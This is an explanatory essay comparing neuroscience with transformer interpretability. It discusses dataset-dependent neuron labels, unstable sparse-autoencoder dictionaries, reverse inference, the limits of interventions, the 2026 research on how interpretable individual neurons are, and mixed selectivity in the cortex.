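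When there is no known answer to check a method against, the test is whether the method leads to a prediction that a further experiment confirms. Lindsay gives the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits in noisy images. Suppose an analysis separates the activity related to the digit from the activity related to the noise. Removing the noise-related part should then make the network more accurate. If it doesn't, the analysis has produced only an appealing story. Lindsay grades methods on four levels, from uninterpretable results up to confirmed predictions.

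The paper proposes a research programme and reports no such trials of its own, but it cites earlier evidence against judging a cell's importance by its tuning. Neuroscientists have long assumed that sharply tuned cells matter most to what a region does. Several studies of artificial networks found that sharp tuning mattered far less for performance than this assumption implies, and was sometimes associated with worse performance. Lindsay concludes that, for the brain, "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

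### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried labelling neurons in the usual way, from the texts that activate each one most. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, so they are closer to coordinates of the residual stream than to MLP neurons.

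The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only one of these datasets would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

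Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Another result casts doubt on the reading that neuron 221 is polysemantic. The researchers also picked random directions in the 768-dimensional space, which the model would not be expected to use for anything in particular, and collected the sentences that lay furthest along each one. Annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets. The researchers suggest that this happens because BERT places sentences with similar content near one another and each dataset occupies its own part of the space. The far edge of a dataset in almost any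 direction is therefore likely to be a cluster of similar sentences. A neuron may appear to have one meaning when tested on one dataset and several when tested on four, when both impressions come from the datasets.

A few directions do seem to keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

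Mixed datasets are an obvious remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels are less prone to the illusion because each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large and varied text collection, and because it studied neurons that promote one particular next word. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

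No dataset can remove the problem entirely, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible texts that are ten tokens long. A researcher with complete access can measure a part's response to any text, but must still base every label on a sample.

### Dictionaries that change with the starting point

If single neurons are unreliable units, a sparse autoencoder might supply better ones. This is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given a list of activations h, it computes

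z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

where z is a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from it. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D gives its direction in activation space. Together, the columns form a dictionary.

Training starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. If the dictionary listed the features that the model uses, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, with different seeds. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if the angle between their directions was less than about 46 degrees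 (a cosine similarity above 0.7).

Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries a quarter of that size, trained on a much smaller model, shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

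Larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, longer training increased agreement, and an older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type mainly used in the 2025 study. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so comparing them doesn't show that the problem shrank between 2025 and 2026.

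Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. The features that rarely came back, called unstable, had less effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

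Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the region of activation space that they covered did. For example, two runs may recover the same plane but use different pairs of directions to describe positions on it. For these features, the network seems to have structure that is larger than a single feature, and the division into individual features comes partly from the autoencoder.

Reproducibility would not be sufficient proof anyway, since a method can make the same mistake every time. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found voxels that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for artificial networks, including a finding that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features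 from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

The paper recommends running each method on both the trained network and a randomized copy, and counting only results that exceed those from the copy. This adds a useful item to Olah's list, because a neuroscientist cannot obtain a brain that is identical except for random connections.

### Reverse inference when the rates are exact

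Complete recordings do not remove the problem of reverse inference, the step from a part's activity to the process behind it. Russell Poldrack analysed it in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) using Bayes' rule. If L stands for "language is involved" and A for "the unit is active", the rule is

P(L given A) = P(A given L) × P(L) / [P(A given L) × P(L) + P(A given not L) × P(not L)]

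Most people would call a unit a language unit if it were active in 80% of language cases and 35% of all other cases. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases when language makes up half of them and when it makes up a tenth.

| | Language is half of cases | Language is a tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Language cases with the unit active | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Other cases with the unit active | 175 of 500 | 315 of 900 |
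| All cases with the unit active | 575 | 395 |
| Chance of language when the unit is active | 70% | 20% |

The unit behaves the same way in both columns. The answer falls from 70% to 20% because the other cases have become so common that 35% of them outnumber 80% of the target cases.

The calculation is shorter with odds, because seeing the unit active multiplies the odds of language by 80/35, or about 2.3, whatever they were before. Poldrack found the same multiplier for Broca's area in a database of brain-imaging results, where a 20 mm cube of tissue was active in 19% of language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8% of others (199 of 2,353). By a common convention, a multiplier between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

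Coarse measurement accounts for some of that weakness. The multiplier rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 mm and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 mm. With full access to a transformer, a researcher can measure both rates exactly for a single neuron on any chosen set of texts. But the multiplier is a property of the unit, so if a neuron really is active in 80% of legal texts and 35% of all other texts, measuring those rates exactly won't make the inference any stronger.

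Complete access lets researchers combine evidence from many units. Five units, each with a multiplier of 2.3, would together raise the probability of language from 10% to 87% if all were active at once, provided that their activity in other cases was independent. Poldrack suggested that sets of brain regions might be more selective than single regions for much the same reason. In a transformer, researchers can record all the units together and check how far the independence assumption holds.

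### How far interventions go

Optimists reply that researchers don't need to infer meaning from activity because they can change the activity and observe the result. Olah's essay gives examples from other kinds of network. Switching off certain neurons in an image generator removed trees or windows from its pictures, and switching off certain features in a game-playing system made it unable to see one enemy but left its other skills intact. For language models, the best-known case is a version of Claude that Anthropic released briefly in 2024. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's report on a conference where Olah gave the keynote, describes how researchers found the activity pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it. The model then steered conversations to the bridge, whatever people asked.

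Intervening on a neuron shows whether it affects how the model handles Korean text or is merely active when that text appears, which a correlation cannot show. It also tests the neuron's label against something other than the examples that suggested it. For instance, if Bolukbasi and colleagues had increased neuron 221's activation, they might have learned whether it had any consistent effect.

But intervening on a unit with two effects will confirm both without making the unit more selective. Someone who later observes the unit active, without intervening, still has to use Bayes' rule to infer what its activity indicates. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. The Donkey Kong transistors were found by intervening exactly on a fully known machine.

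In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interventions single out one explanation even in ideal conditions. They trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be calculated in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

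The researchers searched the network for parts that could compute XOR on their own, and found many that did so perfectly. Each of these parts had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons stood for. The researchers also started with a proposed algorithm and searched for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the network.

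These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where the explanations could differ. A large language model has far more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, but also far more parts from which someone could construct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes part of the problem to redundancy, since a network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It recommends more varied and targeted interventions to tell these pathways apart.

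Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting any explanation that supports correct predictions and reliable control, rather than demanding a single true one. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of dictionaries. By that standard, two incompatible accounts of a network can both be good if they agree on the inputs people have tested. They may still make different predictions about new inputs, so an account needs testing on the kinds of input where it will be used.

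## How mixed are the neurons of current transformers?

One of the best-known polysemantic neurons, in an image network, responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For years researchers treated it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things into single neurons. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used language models to explain neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures appear in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

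*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), which reported the median of 0, concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders and other trained dictionaries. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) traces the move to three observations: single neurons responded to unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons.

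In 2026, several groups studied neurons again and found most of them much easier to describe than before. The improvement came from newer models, better software for writing descriptions, and different choices about what to look at. It did not come from more precise recordings, because researchers could already record every activation exactly in 2023.

### One neuron, two poles

The gated neurons of many current models can have negative activations as well as positive ones. A gated neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, g = w_g · h′ and u = w_u · h′, and combines them:

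a = σ(g) × u

Here σ(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. So g works as a gate, and when the gate is open, u determines the sign of the activation. If g is 3, the activation is close to 6 when u is 2 and close to −6 when u is −2.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work out which inputs produce each sign. With the gate open, the activation is close to the product of g and u, and that product can be rewritten as a difference of two squares:

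g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

A neuron has a large positive activation only when u + g is large, and a large negative activation only when u − g is far from zero. These two quantities depend on the directions w_u + w_g and w_u − w_g in the residual stream, which are nearly at right angles. The texts that make a neuron strongly positive therefore need not have anything in common with the texts that make it strongly negative.

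A researcher who ranks texts by the size of the activation and ignores its sign will mix texts with positive and negative activations, and may well call the neuron polysemantic. Treating each sign as a separate unit, which Cammarata calls a pole, avoids this. Since a neuron adds a · v to the residual stream, its positive pole adds positive multiples of v and its negative pole adds positive multiples of −v. Splitting neurons into poles doubles the number of units to describe, but it requires no extra training, and each pole has one input direction and one output direction.

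### Circuits built from neurons

If neurons were as mixed as the 2023 results suggested, explaining even a simple behaviour should take a great many of them. Arora and colleagues tested this with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and also handle longer openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of examples to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, replaced all other activations with their averages and measured how much of the preference remained.

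About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same accuracy.

Arora and colleagues attribute most of the difference between their results and earlier ones to what the earlier studies measured. Those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is the sum of one vector from each neuron, so each coordinate combines contributions from thousands of neurons. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

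They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. When they suppressed the group associated with Texas, the model named the capital of a different state. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting one neuron associated with capitals changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

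A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning. The test covers one behaviour at a time, so it would give the same result even if all 200 agreement neurons did something else in texts about cooking. In the capitals example, the researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand and excluded 12 others from all their circuits. The study does show that a model can carry out a particular computation with relatively few neurons, which was one of the main things that dictionaries were supposed to reveal.

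### Counting jobs

From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that, across all kinds of text, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The offshoots are important to his argument because he thinks researchers mistook them for arbitrary mixtures. He describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't followed the neuron through training would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers. Another neuron, for the Titanic, also responded to texts that seemed unrelated to the ship. The next word in those texts was often "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it examined only the preceding words.

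Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. With ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same training data and size, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks mix functions because they run out of neurons, since the smallest networks should then be the most mixed.

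The 90% figure depends on two judgments. The first is what counts as a single job, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. The second is how weak an activation can be before a researcher ignores it, because weaker activations usually bring in a wider range of related texts. Cammarata acknowledges both and describes his essay as a working hypothesis. The first judgment is harder to settle. An observer who counts two triggers as connected because the neuron grew from one to the other will find fewer polysemantic neurons than an observer who requires the triggers to resemble each other now, even if both are looking at the same neurons.

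Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this dependence on judgment in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. At every token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its next-token predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

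To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output on different occasions, then grouped occasions with similar connections into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to one mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers say some neurons are polysemantic by any standard.

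They then tested their written descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model that had only the description predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that any simulation could repair.
- AI agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

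Comparison with random text is an easy test, because even a vague description such as "legal language" would separate a neuron's passages from most other writing. The newly written texts are better evidence because they test what the descriptions predict about inputs that nobody had used to produce them. Lindsay recommends this kind of test for methods in neuroscience.

Those texts still came from people and agents who were trying to activate a neuron whose label they knew. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions also hold for gibberish, malformed tokens, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. Unexpected behaviour is most likely on these inputs, and descriptions based on ordinary text are most likely to be wrong there,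 as the labels from single datasets were for BERT.

### What a neuron adds

The work described so far mostly starts with what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what a neuron contributes when it fires. A neuron's output vector v is fixed, so researchers can examine it directly.

They translated vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input of a computation changes each output. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Applying that map to v gives a list of the words that v makes the model more likely to use.

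One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active when the text concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to combine computer security with the New Testament if we look only at what triggers it, but its output has one function, which is to add the name "John" in both cases. A description that other researchers had generated automatically from its activations didn't mention the name.

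Shone and Dunlap report three findings, one for each observation that had turned researchers away from neurons. They tested these findings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the layers largely share one set of coordinates.
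- Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to that fact. Facts are therefore distributed but still readable.

The "John" neuron's activations alone could not have shown whether it performs one operation with many uses or holds several unrelated features. In Anderson's terms, adding "John" is the neuron's working, and the password program and the Gospel are two of its uses.

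The 1% figure counts only cases in which a neuron contributes unrelated concepts at the same moment. A vector that mattered for one concept in legal text and a different one in computer code would not count. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also from Anthropic, describe neurons as contributing to several features depending on context, but they assume this from the start and do not test it.

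The lens also involves averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. They grouped activations into clusters, computed a separate Jacobian for each and discounted the clusters that gave poor results. The revised lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The original lens therefore gives a vector's typical effect, which may differ from its effect in a particular text. Switching neurons off is a useful check because it measures the effect in that text.

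In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether such readings are good enough to use. They chose neurons by their triggers and outputs, with no additional training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. It would be hard to get these results if the neurons' labels mostly reflected chance features of the examples.

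### Weak activations

Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's effect on the model comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that its strongest activations are the easiest to describe. Researchers disagree about how mixed the activations in between are.

Researchers suspected some time ago that neurons' smaller activations might be mixed. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post on LessWrong, discusses an activation function that Anthropic designed to discourage superposition. The function made neurons easier to interpret but the model less accurate. An extra normalization step restored the accuracy, and Anthropic's researchers came to believe it did so partly by letting superposition back in through the smaller activations.

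Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP does instead of reconstructing a set of activations. One test measured how easily a judge could distinguish texts that activate one unit from texts that activate others. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. With samples from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' did. A neuron's broader activations formed several coherent clusters, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

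*NeuronScope* (2026) also provides evidence that some neurons are mixed. Its method splits a neuron's activations into separate components before describing them. In three open models, the resulting descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than descriptions written in a single pass. Splitting would have helped much less if every neuron had a single role at all activation strengths.

Neurons also did badly on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that represents each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in its top example. The figure for neurons was close to 0%, though it reached 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. Models probably represent common phrases, but not with one neuron for each.

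Yet Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both input and output direction. Across the 13 transcoders they studied, these "neuron features" were rare in early layers but made up about half or more of the active features in late ones. A neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the texts that activated the neuron.

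This is relevant to the instability of dictionaries, in which many features appear or vanish depending on the random seed. The table shows how many of a transcoder's features reappeared when the researchers retrained it with a different seed.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that reappeared | Of those, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
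| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP. Their counts support a weaker claim for large dictionaries, since in a dictionary of a million features, about half of those that reappeared matched no single neuron. In small dictionaries, though, most of the reproducible features are individual neurons recovered indirectly.

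Whether to ignore weak activations depends on what a researcher wants to know. Keeping only the strongest neurons, with one trained correction to their combined output, reproduced Gemma 3 4B's predictions better than transcoders did. It reproduced the layer's exact output less well, which suggests that much of the detail in a transcoder's dictionary makes little difference to the model's predictions. However, a weak activation that matters once in a million tokens would barely change the average loss on ordinary text, so this measure can miss rare cases.

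### Larger models and expert routing

Goodfire's 92.2% came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts on LessWrong as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token to stay within that limit.

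In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
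| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts are consistent with the finding that most neurons have one main job, since 286,000 neurons could each have a simple role. But even then, the model would not be easy to understand. Arora and colleagues give the same warning about their much smaller circuits, which contain too many neurons for a person to interpret without grouping them.

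The figure for Goodfire's model was also favourable, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. According to inneratom-ai, counting the shared expert raises the proportion of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of within each layer, lowers it to 12% for the same loss.

Expert routing may also explain some of the neurons' selectivity. A neuron inside an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends there. If those tokens are already similar, the neuron will appear selective even if it would respond to many other things. To check this, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from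 sorting the tokens. The group has not run the check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not carry over. Even where the selectivity comes from routing, the neurons are still selective when the model runs, because the router always sorts the tokens.

None of this tests Cammarata's 90% directly. The group plans a separate study in which it will label neurons for that purpose.

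### An error that better resolution would not fix

In both the cortex and transformers, part of the apparent sharing came from how researchers measured it. Some of the overlap in the cortex disappeared when neuroscientists mapped each person separately. Similarly, transformer neurons looked less mixed when researchers separated positive from negative activations and examined the neurons' outputs as well as what activates them.

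The causes were different. A brain scan can lose the information that would separate two neighbouring patches before researchers see it. The researchers who first labelled transformer neurons lost no such information, because they had each neuron's signed activation on every token and the vector v in the weights. Even a perfect list of the texts that activate the "John" neuron would include both password cracking and the Gospels, and a longer list would only have made the neuron look more mixed.

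Brain researchers mostly can't make sense of mixed neurons by reading their outputs. A transformer neuron's contribution always lies along one vector, whereas a cortical cell affects many other cells through separate connections, which can differ in strength.

Earlier circuit studies treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as if they were neurons, a mistake that resembles blur in brain imaging. Each coordinate is a sum over a whole layer, as a voxel is a sum over a block of tissue. But the layer's arithmetic mixes the neurons, not their closeness to each other, and researchers could avoid the mixing by reading the activations before they are summed.

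## Do brains and transformers mix functions for the same reasons?

Neuroscientists have mostly argued that mixing helps a brain compute, whereas interpretability researchers have mostly attributed mixing in transformers to a shortage of neurons. The difference matters to anyone trying to separate what a mixed unit represents, because separation removes the computation if the unit combines variables in order to compute with them, but loses nothing if the unit holds unrelated features only to save space.

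Before comparing causes, we need to know whether single cortical cells serve more than one function. Electrodes can show this because they record individual cells, but brain scans can't.

### Recordings from single cells

The best-known evidence comes from the responses of 237 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, analysed by a group that included Stefano Fusi, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In some blocks of trials, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In others, it had to look at the two objects in the right order. Four choices for the first object, three for the second and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

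Most cells responded to at least one of the three variables, and many responded to particular combinations. One cell fired when object C came first, and more strongly in the blocks with the matching test. Another fired mostly for objects A and D in second place, but only in the looking blocks and only if C had come first.

The group also tested how much information the combinations carried. They added noise to each cell's responses so that its average was the same for both kinds of test, which meant that no cell distinguished between the tests by the usual criterion. A decoder that read the whole population could still be used to identify which test the monkey was expecting, because the cells' responses to particular combinations still differed. Averaging each cell's responses over all the objects, as neuroscientists often do, would have hidden these differences.

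*Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Association Cortex* (Zhang, Aflalo and colleagues, 2017) reports similar evidence from a woman who had lost the use of her hands through a spinal injury seven years earlier. Electrodes recorded from a 4 mm by 4 mm patch of her parietal cortex, in an area that earlier work had linked to grasping. She either attempted or only imagined squeezing a hand or shrugging a shoulder, on the left or the right. She also spoke the words "left" and "right" in some trials.

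Cells in this small patch responded to all of these conditions, though fewer responded to speech, and more weakly. One cell fired when she attempted or imagined moving her right hand. Another fired only when she attempted to move her left hand. The researchers found no separate groups of cells for the different movements. A brain scan would also have shown the patch active for hand, shoulder and speech, and in this case they did share cells.

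Zhang and colleagues compared the population's activity across the eight movement conditions and found that the mixing was only partial. Activity patterns for the same body part were strongly correlated even when the side or strategy differed, while patterns for the hand and the shoulder had low correlations even when side and strategy matched. Body part therefore determined how the cells represented side and strategy, an arrangement the researchers call partially mixed selectivity.

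Low correlations mean that the hand and shoulder patterns lie nearly at right angles, so a decoder can read one with little interference from the other. Individual cells respond to both, but their patterns across the population stay separate, so this is polysemanticity without superposition. The recordings come from one person and nearly all the variables concern movement, so they can't show how cells elsewhere respond to variables from unrelated domains.

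### Does the cortex have functional cell types?

Neuroscientists disagree sharply about whether cells with mixed functions still fall into a few types, each with its own characteristic mixture. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a 2023 conference session at which one side cited cells in visual cortex that respond most to one direction of motion, and prefrontal cells in rats that fire only during decisions. The other side regarded such cells as exceptions. Liam Paninski, a statistician and neuroscientist at Columbia, argues that older studies usually lowered one electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter neighbouring cells that respond to a range of stimuli. If so, this method made the cortex look more specialized than it is.

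*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes recordings from about 14,000 cells in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice all did the same task, turning a wheel to bring an image to the middle of a screen for a drop of water. For each cell, the researchers estimated how strongly its firing depended on eight variables, including the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the reward and whisker movement. These eight estimates made each cell a point in an eight-dimensional space. If cells come in types, the points in a region should form separate clumps.

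An algorithm can divide any cloud of points into groups, so the researchers compared each region with artificial data drawn from a single smooth cloud with the same average and correlations, and divided into groups in the same way. The real groups were better separated than the artificial ones in only three regions: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary area for touch. Clustering weakened from sensory regions towards regions associated with cognition.

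Columbia's Zuckerman Institute announced the 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature*, under the title *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. In the announcement, Fusi said of specialist neurons, "We're saying they are the exceptions. They're not the rule." Posani compared the result to a map of voters' opinions, with clear clusters from a distance and a mixture of views close up. The researchers found clusters when they pooled cells from across the cortex, which shows that their test can detect them.

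The announcement describes neurons in primary sensory areas as specialized, which is slightly stronger than the 2024 analysis supports. The activity of the neuron groups in the primary visual area depended on a mixture of variables, including whisker movement, contrast, choice and the side on which the image had recently been more likely to appear, so a cell can belong to a group and still respond to several things. Posani and colleagues also note that the groups were not well separated even in this area.

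The negative result for other regions has limits too. The model explained an average of 16% of the variation in a cell's firing, and the clustering test included only regions with at least 50 well-fitted cells. Types of cell might appear with a richer set of tasks, and Fusi allows that neurons might respond differently in emotional, real-world situations. Still, the evidence counts against a cortex made mostly of single-purpose cells, at least for the variables in this task.

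### What a product of two variables adds

A linear readout is a cell or unit that adds its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that highly specialized neurons prevent such a readout from producing many responses that depend on several variables together.

The standard example is XOR, or "a or b but not both". Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and suppose one cell encodes a and another encodes b. The readout responds when the weighted sum pa + qb exceeds a threshold t. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so t ≥ 0. It must respond to a alone and to b alone, so p > t and q > t. Then p + q > 2t ≥ t, so whatever the weights, the readout also responds when a and b are both 1, where it should be silent.

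A third cell that responds to a × b solves the problem, because a weighted sum can now subtract the case in which both are present.

| a | b | a × b | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third cell encodes the product of a and b, so it adds no information beyond what the first two cells carry, but it lets a simple readout use that information. With two cells, the four conditions are the corners of a flat square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Mixing a and b in the third cell adds a dimension, which lifts one corner off the plane so that a flat surface can separate the two pairs.

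The cell must respond non-linearly to the combination of a and b. If its response were only a weighted sum, such as a + b, all four conditions would still lie in one plane. Neuroscientists call a weighted-sum response linear mixed selectivity, and the useful kind non-linear mixed selectivity.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* describes a task in which animals had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to choose between left and right. The reward's location was the XOR of the two cues. Neurons that carried this signal were spread in a gradient across the back of the cortex. Some responded to only one type of trial, so a fairly small number of cells represented the reward's direction accurately.

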